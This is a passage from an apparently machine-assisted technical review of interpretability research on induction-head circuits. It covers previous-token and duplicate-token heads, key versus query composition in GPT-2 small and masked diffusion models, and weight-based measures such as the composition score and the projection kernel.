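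Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later applied causal scrubbing to the whole circuit. With MLPs free to act on every path, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. When only direct interactions between heads remained inside the circuit, it kept 22%, even though this version left the inputs to the induction heads' queries unrestricted. Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter. The figures cover the whole circuit, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from the induction heads' keys.

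Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" induction heads and found them by patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Apart from the start of the text, 5.8 attends most to "went", but gives it less than 10% of its attention. Head 5.9 attends to "went" and also to tokens before the first "John". Both heads contribute to the task. With the two heads that work against the right answer removed, the circuit's logit difference falls from 4.07 to 3.33 when 5.9 is also removed, and to 3.83 when 5.8 is removed instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads amplify the position signal, but report no separate search for the heads that feed the keys of 5.8 and 5.9.

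Wang and colleagues also say they did not have time to check the K-composition in the weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done for a two-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* has since found a link between heads 4.11 and 5.5 in the weights, though the signal it identified means "follows a name" rather than "follows John".

### Later searches for the same connection

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls this the most-replicated task in its field and uses the 26 heads to validate six search algorithms. Its comparison ranks whole heads, so an algorithm can succeed by finding heads 4.11 and 5.5 without showing that 4.11 feeds the keys of 5.5.

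Even patching whole heads can easily miss the previous-token heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared six combinations of corruption method and measure. With a threshold of two standard deviations from the average effect, head 5.5 stood out in all six combinations, but heads 4.11, 2.2 and 6.9 did not stand out in any.

Gradient-based searches can also underestimate the effect of 4.11. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with actual patching of whole heads on 50 prompts. Actual patching gave 4.11 an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A correction for curvature raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, which conflicts with its attention to the previous token, but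 this label does not affect the measured error.

This underestimate may help explain the results of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which used gradients to score individual connections. It found that scores for connections leaving the previous-token and induction heads centred on zero, while those for connections leaving the name movers did not. However, most connections from any head probably contribute little to the task, so the scores could centre on zero even if the connection from 4.11 to 5.5 is strong.

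Other automated searches recovered only parts of the route. In the run that Conmy and colleagues describe, ACDC found nine heads, all previous-token, S-inhibition or name mover heads. These were enough to complete the task, but none was an induction head, so the connection into an induction head's keys was missing. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) recovered head 2.2 but not 4.11, and describes the previous-token heads as having a minor role.

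*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) came closer to replicating the result with a more targeted search, which ranked heads by their relevance to the induction heads at the position of "went". The search found 4.11, and 2.2 also ranked near the top. It also found relevant heads that Wang and colleagues' account does not include, which fits the signs of redundancy in the original study.

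Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, separated keys from queries without patching. Their method works backwards from a head in one ordinary run of the model, dividing credit among the earlier components that contributed to its attention scores or values. They applied it to all four induction heads, including the fuzzy ones, on 100 prompts. The table gives the median rank of each type of earlier head and how often it appeared. It omits the first layer, whose heads received high credit on every prompt, so 3.0 is the only duplicate-token head in the table.

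| Earlier heads | Through the keys | Through the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | rank 3, found in 98% | rank 10, found in 36% |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | rank 8, found in 10% | rank 1, found in 100% |

The results for the keys match the patching experiment, but those for the queries appear to contradict it. Head 3.0 contributes more to the queries than any other head outside the first layer, although patching found no significant effect for the queries. Its contribution also depends on the repeated name. When the prompts used three different names, its share of the credit across keys, queries and values together fell from 5.58% to 0.47%, and the share of head 4.11 fell from 2.92% to 0.46%.

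Chen and colleagues point out that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary. For queries, this could happen because of the softmax. If 3.0 adds the same amount to the score of every position, the softmax cancels it and the attention doesn't change, but the method still attributes part of the score at "went" to 3.0. A signal that means only "this name is a repeat" could act like this. A pointer would have to raise the score at "went" above the others, and patching 3.0 into the queries should then reduce the attention to "went".

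## Induction heads fed through the query

Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads in both two-layer models and GPT-2 small. The evidence for composition through the query comes from two other findings. Olsson and colleagues report that some induction heads in GPT-2 follow a position pointer, and Catruna and Radoi found that induction heads in masked diffusion models build their queries from neighbouring tokens. Catruna and Radoi's finding is much better documented, but the query in their models receives a token's identity instead of a position.

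### Adding one by rotation

On the query route, the induction head must turn "position 0" into "position 1" and "position 57" into "position 58" with a single fixed matrix. A position encoding made of sines and cosines allows this. In a set of exercises on Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, readers build both heads by hand from such an encoding.

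One pair of coordinates places position n on a circle, at the point

p_n = (cos αn, sin αn)

Rotating a point (x, y) by the angle α gives

R(x, y) = (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α)

and this turns p_n into p_{n+1} for every n. If the query is R p_n, its dot product with the key p_m is cos(α(n + 1 − m)), which is largest at m = n + 1.

At the second "cat" in "cat sat on cat", the duplicate-token head writes a pointer to position 0. With α = 30°, that pointer is (1, 0), and the rotation turns it into (0.87, 0.5), which is the vector for position 1. The table gives the scores for this pair of coordinates and for a second pair with α = 90°.

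| Key position | Token | Score, 30° pair | Score, 90° pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | sat | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | on | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | cat | 0.5 | −1 |

Position 1 scores highest, but with the 30° pair alone its neighbours score almost as high. If the head multiplies these scores by 6, position 1 gets only 51% of the attention. If it instead multiplies each pair's scores by 3 and adds them, the top score is still 6, but position 1 gets 94%. The 90° pair separates neighbours well but repeats every four positions, so the head needs the slower 30° pair to tell position 1 from position 5. The exercises use four pairs.

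The exercises keep the duplicate-token head from attending to its own position by adding a score for equal tokens and subtracting a score for equal positions. Suppose equal tokens score 6 and the head subtracts 6 times the dot product of the two position vectors. With 30° steps between positions, the second "cat" scores 0 against itself and 6 against the first "cat", which gets 99.7% of the attention.

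A head without this subtraction would split its attention between the two copies and write the average of p_0 and p_3. The induction head could still recover the pointer, because the stream at position 3 also contains p_3, and subtracting half of p_3 from the average leaves p_0 at half strength. Duplicate-token heads that partly attend to themselves could therefore still be a source of pointers.

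The two routes should behave differently when a token has occurred many times. On the key route, the key after each earlier copy matches the query in full. On the query route, the duplicate-token head divides its attention among the copies, which weakens every pointer. Suppose a full match scores 6, there are five earlier copies, and 45 other positions score 0. On the key route, the five tokens that followed those copies get 98% of the attention in total. On the query route, each scores only 6/5 = 1.2, and their total falls to 27%. Researchers could look for this difference without patching anything, though layer norm could reduce it by rescaling the stream.

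### What was published about GPT-2

The published report of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 is a single short paragraph, in which Olsson and colleagues write that they have "seen evidence" of the mechanism and outline how it works. They give no head numbers, composition scores, attention patterns or patching results, and they don't say which of the four sizes of GPT-2 they examined. The models they trained for the paper could not have provided the evidence, because none of them adds position to the residual stream.

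In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum lists likely induction heads in other openly available models, such as head 20 of layer 21 in GPT-2 XL. Lieberum identified them by their behaviour on repeated text, which is the same on both routes.

Later work sometimes treats the query route as better established than this. Li and colleagues write that earlier research discovered both mechanisms in two-layer attention-only models, and cite Elhage and colleagues among others. But the position scheme in Elhage and colleagues' model ruled out pointer arithmetic. The statement about GPT-2 deserves some weight because it comes from the group that worked out the key route in detail, but readers cannot check it.

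### Does GPT-2 have the necessary parts?

A pointer mechanism needs position vectors that a fixed matrix can move forward, an earlier head that copies them, and a later head that uses them in its query.

GPT-2's position vectors partly meet the first requirement, even though the model learned them during training and nothing forced them to lie on circles. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia analyzed the 1,024 position vectors of GPT-2 small, each with 768 entries. Three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance, and in those dimensions the vectors form a helix. A helix is a circle stretched along an axis, so moving one position forward is a rotation plus a small shift. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, and all but GPT-2 XL show a clear helix. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so a head could read position with little interference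 from the words.

The helix alone is probably too coarse to point to one exact token. If it made ten full turns over 1,024 positions, each step would rotate it by 3.5°. If the target had the top score of 6, its neighbours would score 5.99, and the head would attend to them almost as strongly. An exact pointer would have to use finer differences outside the three main dimensions. This may be easier near the start of a text, where the position vectors in OpenAI's models are further apart.

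It is less clear what GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ones in their circuit copy the position of the token's earlier occurrence, but they didn't have time to confirm this by examining how the OV matrices act on position embeddings.

*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes a related mechanism, in which GPT-2 "appears to" measure how far apart two copies of a token are. In the post's simplified version, two attention heads supply the difference between two nearby position vectors, and the feed-forward layer contains a pair of neurons for each of several reference points along the curve of positions. Near a reference point the curve is almost straight, so the difference vector there is roughly proportional to the distance. Both neurons in a pair receive the same noise, but only one also receives the distance signal,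 so subtracting one from the other removes the noise. The post shows that a transformer could do this, but it includes no measurements from GPT-2. To find "sat", the model would also have to combine the distance, "three positions back", with its own position.

The best evidence that GPT-2 uses position in a query comes from heads that don't perform induction. In the sentence about Mary and John, the output of the S-inhibition heads feeds into the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues separated the position signal in that output from the name signal by patching in output from altered sentences. Some sentences swapped the first two names, which changed the position of the first "John" but not the repeated name. Others used different names in the same positions.

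| S-inhibition output taken from | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 3.55 |
| Same positions, unrelated names | 2.45 |
| Same repeated name, first two names swapped | −0.99 |

With the position signal reversed, the model prefers "John". Across all six combinations tested, position had more than twice the effect of the name's identity (2.31 against 0.99).

This is causal evidence of Q-composition with positional content in a trained language model, but the signal differs from the proposed induction pointer. The name movers only have to tell the two names' positions apart, so a coarse signal is enough. The signal also doesn't appear to be an absolute position. Wang and colleagues patched in output from sentences with longer openings, which shifted every position but kept the distance between the two copies of the name the same. The logit difference barely changed, from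 3.56 to 3.57, whereas a copied position embedding would have pointed to the wrong place in the shorter sentence. Wang and colleagues expect that most of the signal encodes relative position.

### Reconciling the pointer with the null result

The same study patched earlier heads into the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads and found no significant effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Olsson and colleagues, who may have looked at other heads or at a larger GPT-2. They may also have inferred the mechanism from weights, which show what information a head could read but not how much the head relies on that information for a given text.

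A coarse pointer could reconcile the results even if both groups studied the same heads. It would raise the scores of all positions near the target by almost the same amount. In a sentence of 15 to 20 tokens, every position is near the target, so the softmax would cancel most of the effect. Patching the pointer would then change little, which is consistent with the null result from short sentences. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same pointer could direct the head to the right passage while the keys picked out the exact token.

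A counterfactual text that keeps the repeat but moves the earlier copy would be more informative, but neither Olsson and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report patching an induction head's query from one.

### Rebuilding position where the stream lacks it

Rotary encodings keep position out of the values, so the exercises on Transformer Circuits have readers build the key route for models that use these encodings.

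Nanda suggested that such a model could still recover position from causal attention. If a first-layer head at position n attends equally to every position up to and including its own, the start token gets 1/(n + 1) of the attention, which is 0.5 at position 1 and 0.33 at position 2. Trained models learn averages of this kind. In the diffusion models of Catruna and Radoi, the stream at a single position contains no information about what fraction of the text is masked before the first attention layer. After that layer, a linear readout explains 82% to 91% of the variance in that fraction.

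Such an average needs further processing before it can serve as a pointer. The shares at positions 100 and 101 are 0.0099 and 0.0098, which are hard to tell apart. Moving forward one position also requires replacing a share u with u/(1 + u), which no fixed matrix can do for all positions. A feed-forward layer would first have to convert the share into something like points on a circle. The duplicate-token head could then copy the result in the second layer, and the induction head could use it in the third at the earliest. The key route needs only two attention layers and no such conversion, so training is unlikely to favour the pointer in these models.

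### A memory model that resembles the query route

Li and colleagues connect the query route to the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential account of how people recall lists of words. In CMR, a slowly changing context vector accompanies the words:

t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

Here t_i is the context after word i, t_i^IN is the context that word i brings in, β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the context's length at one. While studying a list, the model links each word to the context just before it, in both directions. During recall, a word brings back its old context, and the updated context then retrieves the next word.

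Li and colleagues treat the context as a kind of position vector. On this reading, retrieving a word's old context corresponds to the duplicate-token head, and using the updated context to find a word corresponds to the induction head's query. CMR needs no rotation because updating the context produces the step to the next word.

They then tested how well CMR describes attention heads in 12 models, including GPT-2, models from the Pythia family, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. For each head, they averaged the attention scores at each distance from the earlier copy of the current token and fitted CMR's four parameters to that curve. For the 20 heads that matched repeated tokens best, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. These heads attend more to tokens close to the matching one, and more to those after it than before it, a pattern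 also seen when people recall a list.

A good CMR fit does not show that a head uses the query route, because CMR can also behave like the key route. If β is 1 and each word brings in only a fixed context, the context is just the latest word. CMR then stores each word under its predecessor and uses the current word to look up what followed it earlier, which is how the key route works. CMR also fits some heads well in models with rotary encodings, which have no ready-made position to copy. It even fits a duplicate-token head well.

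Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best. In most models, this harmed in-context learning on ordinary text more than removing the same number of random heads did. The result suggests that these heads matter, but it doesn't show what feeds their queries. The paper reports that CMR resembles the query route in structure and real heads in behaviour, but it leaves open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

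### Masked diffusion models

Suppose a text contains "cat sat on" and, elsewhere, "cat [MASK] on". A masked diffusion model should fill in "sat", but its induction heads can't find a match from the mask symbol alone, so they have to use the neighbouring words.

Catruna and Radoi compared such models with ordinary next-token models of the same design, training three of each type and depth on the same web text. All the models were attention-only, with one, two or three layers, 16 heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The residual stream included position embeddings, so later heads could use position information.

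The test texts consisted of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The researchers masked some tokens in one copy and measured how much higher the model's log probability for the right token was than in a control text without the repeat. In two-layer diffusion models, this induction score averaged 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first and 4.07 nats when it came second. A gain of 4.13 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 62.

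The diffusion models' advantage over next-token models depended on both neighbours of the mask being visible. When the only visible tokens nearby were to the left of the mask, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 and the matched next-token models scored 3.46. With both sides visible, the diffusion models scored 4.39. A next-token model already has a useful token at the position where it forms its query, while a diffusion model has to fetch one. That may explain part of the gap on left context, although the models' training objectives also differ.

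#### The heads that supply the neighbours

To find the circuit, Catruna and Radoi used versions of the diffusion models without layer norm. They replaced its variable scaling with a constant, merged it into the weights and briefly retrained the models. This let them split attention scores exactly into contributions from earlier components. The two-layer models kept nearly the same prediction quality, but their forward induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67.

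The researchers then replaced each first-layer head's output with its average over texts without a repeat. In every model, two heads stood out: one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the next. The table gives the range over three models of each depth.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward induction score | 3.54 to 3.88 | 4.51 to 4.73 |
| Drop without the previous-token head | 2.07 to 2.47 | 3.00 to 3.30 |
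| Drop without the next-token head | 1.62 to 2.11 | 2.16 to 3.30 |
| Induction heads in the second layer | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Their attention from the mask to the answer | 0.25 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.70 |

The two drops can add up to more than the score. In one two-layer model, they total 4.21 nats, while the score is 3.59. Catruna and Radoi explain that both ablations disrupt the same later copying step, so their effects overlap.

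Weaker heads add information from two positions away. The score was 0.03 when none of the mask's neighbours matched the source passage, 2.28 when one on each side matched, and 4.29 when two on each side did. Longer matches added almost nothing. The two outer neighbours nearly double the score because they sharpen the induction heads' attention. However, removing one of the heads that supply this information lowers the score by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

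#### Setting the two sides against each other

Conflict prompts tested whether the left and right neighbours can each guide the prediction. The mask stood between tokens X and Y. One source passage, X A Q, matches only the left neighbour and supports A, while the other, J B Y, matches only the right neighbour and supports B.

The six models gave A and B nearly equal probability, with a log-probability difference between −0.01 and 0.32. When both passages supported A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

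Either neighbour alone can therefore steer the prediction. The circuit combines two alternative matches, but each match still requires the neighbour's identity at both the mask and the source.

#### What the query and key contribute

The weights support this picture. The stream that a second-layer head reads is a sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Writing the components at the mask as q_a and those at the source answer as k_b, the attention score is

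Σ_a Σ_b q_a^T W_QK k_b

With 16 first-layer heads and two embeddings, this sum has 18 × 18 = 324 terms. The largest term has the previous-token head on both sides in induction heads that use the left neighbour, and the next-token head on both sides in those that use the right neighbour. Across all the induction heads identified in the six models, this term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term was below 2.4.

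The result is also some evidence against pointer arithmetic, since position was available in the stream but no term involving position embeddings came close to the largest terms. However, a position pointer would be harder to build here than in GPT-2. A duplicate-token head at the mask would attend to other masks, so the model would first have to find the earlier copy of a neighbouring token and then move that pointer to the mask. This would take an extra layer before the induction head could use the pointer.

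These experiments combine head ablation with weight decomposition, and do not patch the queries or keys separately. Removing the previous-token head changes its output at both the mask and the source, so the drop of about two nats could come from the change at either position. The decomposition attributes the score to both, but a large term affects attention only if it is larger at the source than elsewhere. It probably is, because in the conflict prompts, removing one head shifts the prediction to the passage that the other head can still match.

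Path patching could settle the point. The experiment would replace "cat" with "dog" before the mask and patch the previous-token head's new output only into the induction head's query. The left match should then disappear, even though the key at "sat" is unchanged. Patching "dog" only into the key should have a similar effect. The right match through "on" would remain in both cases, so the experiment should also be run with the next-token head patched.

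Catruna and Radoi point out that their results may not carry over to larger diffusion models with MLPs. Diffusion models that corrupt text with random tokens instead of a mask symbol may learn a different circuit.

### A small model tested one input at a time

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested queries, keys and values separately, though on a different task. Each sequence contains a start token, two names, a repeat of one of them and a fixed marker. At the marker, the model must give the name that occurred only once, so the correct answer after "John Mary John" is "Mary". Six names and two possible orders give 60 sequences.

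One of the models had two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second layer at a time and measured the drop in accuracy.

| Input without the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | 93.33% |
| Keys | 26.67% |

The second layer therefore depends far more on the first through its queries than through its keys. The size of the drops should be read with some caution. A model that had only lost the information about which name was repeated could still get half the answers right by chance, so an accuracy near zero suggests that the subtraction also misdirected the second head. Removing an output completely can do this, because the later head never received such inputs in training. Composition also isn't necessary for the task, since a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly.

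This model doesn't perform induction, and the ablation doesn't show what its queries contain. But its marker is the same in every sequence, just as the diffusion models' mask symbol is the same at every hidden position, so neither token identifies what a later head should match. The same is true of the final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John, where GPT-2's name movers also depend on earlier heads for their queries. In ordinary induction, the current token already identifies what to match. Earlier heads can still improve the induction head's query, as they did in Redwood's two-layer model, but the head can find a match without that improvement.

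## Whether weights predict composition in trained language models

In two-layer attention-only models, composition scores linked previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, and patching later supported this link. GPT-2 small is a harder case because a score computed from two heads' weights ignores the MLPs, layer norms and other heads between them. Patching found that heads 4.11 and 2.2 feed the keys of its induction heads, so a good weight-based score should rank these connections highly.

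The composition score predicts composition poorly in trained language models. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose replacing it with the projection kernel, which ranks connections from head 4.11 to induction heads among the model's 20 strongest key connections. But the projection kernel also gives 4.11 high scores with many other heads, and the head it ranks as the strongest overall source for keys is not a previous-token head.

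### What the composition score responds to

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads one direction, multiplies what it finds by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along another direction. The QK and OV matrices of a head in GPT-2 small each have 64 channels. Let u_j be the directions the earlier head writes to, with singular values σ_j, and v_i the directions the later head's keys respond to, with singular values τ_i. The squared K-score is then

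Σ_i Σ_j τ_i² σ_j² (v_i · u_j)² / (Σ_i τ_i² × Σ_j σ_j²)

The dot product measures how well two directions line up, and the squared singular values determine its weight in the sum. The sum has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms. When Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted these terms for the highest-scoring pairs of heads, the largest 10 to 100 usually accounted for most of the total. A high score can therefore mean that a few directions with large singular values line up while the rest mostly do not.

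The score gives more weight to strong directions, which is reasonable if the model uses them. But it treats all inputs as equally likely, while real activations cluster in some directions. A channel with a large singular value therefore adds a lot to the score even if the direction it reads rarely occurs in text.

The score also depends on how the weights are stored. Layer norm multiplies each dimension of the stream by a learned factor, and researchers often move this factor into the query, key and value matrices. They also subtract the mean from what each head writes, since layer norm would remove it anyway. Neither step changes the model's output, but only 16 of the 60 connections with the highest composition scores stayed on the list after these steps: 1 of 20 for queries, 4 of 20 for keys and 11 of 20 for values. The library TransformerLens applied this preprocessing by default until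 2026, so two analyses of GPT-2 small could have disagreed only because one used the original weights.

Some of this change is legitimate because the layer norm factors are part of what the model computes, and the original matrices leave them out. The preprocessed weights are therefore better for computing a composition score, but using them doesn't fix the score's emphasis on a few strong directions.

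### The projection kernel

The projection kernel ignores strength and compares only subspaces. For K-composition, one subspace contains every direction the earlier head can write to, and the other contains every direction the later head's keys can read. Both have 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

Principal angles describe how the two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the 64th. The kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

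PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

Identical subspaces score 64, and completely perpendicular ones score 0. If two subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is the number of dimensions they share.

An invented example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose an earlier head writes to direction e1 with strength 10 and to e2 with strength 1, and three later heads each read two directions through their keys.

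| What the later head's keys read | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| e1 with strength 10, e3 with strength 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| e2 with strength 1, e3 with strength 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| e1 and e2 with equal strength | 0.71 | 2 |

The third head can read everything the earlier head writes, but its composition score is lower than that of the first head, which misses one of the two directions. The third head's kernel is the highest. Tilting its second direction by 60° towards e3 would lower its kernel from 2 to 1 + cos² 60° = 1.25.

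The kernel has the opposite weakness. It gives the first two heads the same value, although the second receives only a faint signal, along a direction that the earlier head barely writes to and the second head barely reads from. A high kernel value shows that two heads share many directions, but little information may pass along them.

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have an expected kernel of 64²/768 = 5.33, and Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximation that gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using this for significance tests, because even the most random-looking pairings of trained weights have a noticeably different spread.

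### From two layers to twelve

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried both measures on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The kernel was large for only two key connections, from each previous-token head to the top induction head. The composition score was large for just one of these and was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

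The comparison uses weights and attention patterns but no patching, so it doesn't show that the top induction head depends on both previous-token heads. Such dependence is plausible, because Singh and colleagues found by ablation that several previous-token heads can each direct an induction head, though their composition scores were noisy. The kernel also shows no strong key connection between the second induction head and either previous-token head, so some of the wiring remains unexplained.

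Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But they disagree about the strongest pairs, which are the ones a search would use.

| Input of the later head | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, pairs in the top 3% of either measure |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Keys | 0.844 | −0.110 |
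| Values | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The correlation drops partly because a pair can enter the second column by scoring high on only one measure. Even so, the two measures would give a researcher quite different lists of connections to test.

Several of the kernel's 20 strongest key connections run from previous-token heads, including 4.11 and 5.6, to induction heads. The connections from 4.11 agree with the patching result. Wang and colleagues did not report head 5.6. It can't feed induction head 5.5, which is in the same layer, but it could feed 6.9 or the strong induction heads in layer 7, which are not part of the circuit they studied. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a role for 5.6 on other text.

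The kernel does less well on values. Patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads, but none of these connections is among the kernel's top 20 for values. For queries, however, it correctly identifies a connection from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6.

The kernel is much less sensitive to preprocessing. Of its 60 strongest connections, 57 stayed on the list, including all 20 for keys.

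### A strong source that attends to itself

Head 4.7 has the strongest key connections to later heads overall, followed by 4.11. But its attention pattern shows that 4.7 is an identity head, which attends largely to its own position. It therefore can't fetch the previous token's identity for an induction head's key, even though on weights alone it looks like an even better candidate than 4.11 for feeding induction heads.

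Head 4.7 could still pass on information that an earlier head brought to the position. If head 2.2 has written "preceded by cat" there, 4.7 could copy this into directions that induction heads read. However, the residual stream already carries 2.2's output to every later layer, so the copy may be redundant. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what head 4.7 adds to the information already in the stream. Patching could test this by replacing 4.7's output in an induction head's keys.

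Head 4.11 has high key scores with many later heads, so its connection to induction heads is not unusual. The connection between 4.11 and 5.5 is meaningful because we know that 4.11 attends to the previous token and 5.5 performs induction, and we learn both facts by running the model.

### Two other small language models

The kernel's advantage partly holds in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two models with about half a billion parameters each. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in each model and measured how well the top-ranked pairs picked out heads with a known role in the task about Mary and John. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, where 36 of the 144 heads have such a role.

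They also tested a simplified composition score, which multiplies the earlier head's output matrix W_O by the later head's W_Q or W_K instead of using the full OV and QK matrices.

| Model and input | Projection kernel | Composition score | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, keys | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 |
| GPT-2 small, queries | 0.446 | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| BLOOM-560M, keys | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
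| BLOOM-560M, queries | 0.358 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, keys | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, queries | 0.247 | 0.140 | 0.152 |

The kernel beats the full composition score in every row. But for keys in BLOOM and Qwen, the simplified score does about as well as the kernel, so most of the kernel's advantage in those cases may come from leaving out W_Q and W_V rather than from ignoring the strength of each direction.

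This test is also easier than finding real connections. A measure does well if it ranks pairs that involve known heads highly, whether or not anyone has found that the two heads communicate. For example, a high score between a previous-token head and a name mover would count as a success.

A further difficulty in Qwen2 is that each group of heads shares one set of key weights. All heads in a group get the same key score from any earlier head, so the kernel doesn't show which of them uses the connection. Many recent large models share key weights this way.

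### Splitting heads into singular components

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had already found in *Talking Heads* that raw composition scores in GPT-2 small were "largely noisy and uninterpretable". Heads that patching had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

To fix this, they scored each of a head's 64 channels, or singular components, separately. A connection that uses only one or two components can be lost in the score for the whole head but stand out in the scores for those components.

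This worked for queries. One component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with name mover 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. To check that the components matter, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much more 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. For values, two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 also stood out in its connection to S-inhibition head 7.9.

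It did not work for the key connection from 4.11 to 5.5, where no component stood out. The difference may come from the type of information each head sends. An S-inhibition head mainly has to signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and Merullo and colleagues could switch 9.9 between the two names by moving along a single direction. A previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes more than one direction. If the signal is spread over many directions, no single component will dominate, but the two heads' subspaces can still overlap substantially. This would explain why the projection kernel shows strong key connections from 4.11.

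Merullo and colleagues then searched the weights for new connections into head 9.9. They found four heads that nobody had linked to its copying behaviour, of which 8.3 had the strongest connection. But when they replaced 8.3's output with different amounts of the direction its best component writes, 9.9 did not switch between the two names as it did for the S-inhibition heads. The connection therefore doesn't carry the signal that decides between the names. It may serve another purpose, since on web text 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly continue the passage.

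### Ranking sources for keys and queries separately

Chen and colleagues ranked heads using ordinary runs of GPT-2 small. Previous-token heads came near the top for the induction heads' keys, in agreement with patching. The rankings left out the first layer, however, and including it changes the results.

| Input of the induction heads | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads |
|---|---|---|
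| Keys | rank 7, found in 98% | rank 2, found in 100% |
| Queries | rank 20, found in 36% | rank 1, found in 100% |
| Values | rank 18, found in 88% | rank 2, found in 100% |

Judged by these median ranks alone, duplicate-token heads appear more important than previous-token heads, even for the keys. The change comes from two first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, which Wang and colleagues classified as duplicate-token heads. Both contribute to the induction heads whether or not the text repeats a name. The next table shows how often each head was among the contributors to any of the three inputs.

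| Head | With a repeated name | With three different names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 (duplicate-token) | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 100% | 61.3% |
| 4.11 (previous-token) | 97.2% | 80.5% |

Without the repeat, head 0.1's share of the credit fell only from 13.1% to 10.3%, and head 0.10's from 5.5% to 5.2%. Chen and colleagues compare such heads to a bias term, a constant that a network adds to every input.

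Head 0.1's attention pattern helps explain this. Yamagiwa and colleagues score it 0.918 as an identity head but only 0.133 as a duplicate-token head. At each position, it mostly attends to the current token and writes another version of it. The first-layer heads in Redwood's two-layer model did much the same for the induction heads' queries. A large contribution from head 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the induction head uses the fact that a token is repeated, let alone a pointer to the earlier copy.

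Head 3.0 responds to the repeat, yet patching showed no significant effect through the queries. This would make sense if the head signals only that a token is a repeat. Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that the head's two outlying components separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well on random text.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a related score predicts the effect of ablation. The score measures how much a component's output makes a later head's attention scores vary across key positions, summed over all later heads. To ablate a component, they removed its output from the input of every later attention layer, then measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 in five Pythia models.

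This is good evidence that the score reflects a component's overall influence on later attention. It doesn't validate the score for individual connections, because each removal affects all later heads at once, through their queries and values as well as their keys.

### When several heads share one function

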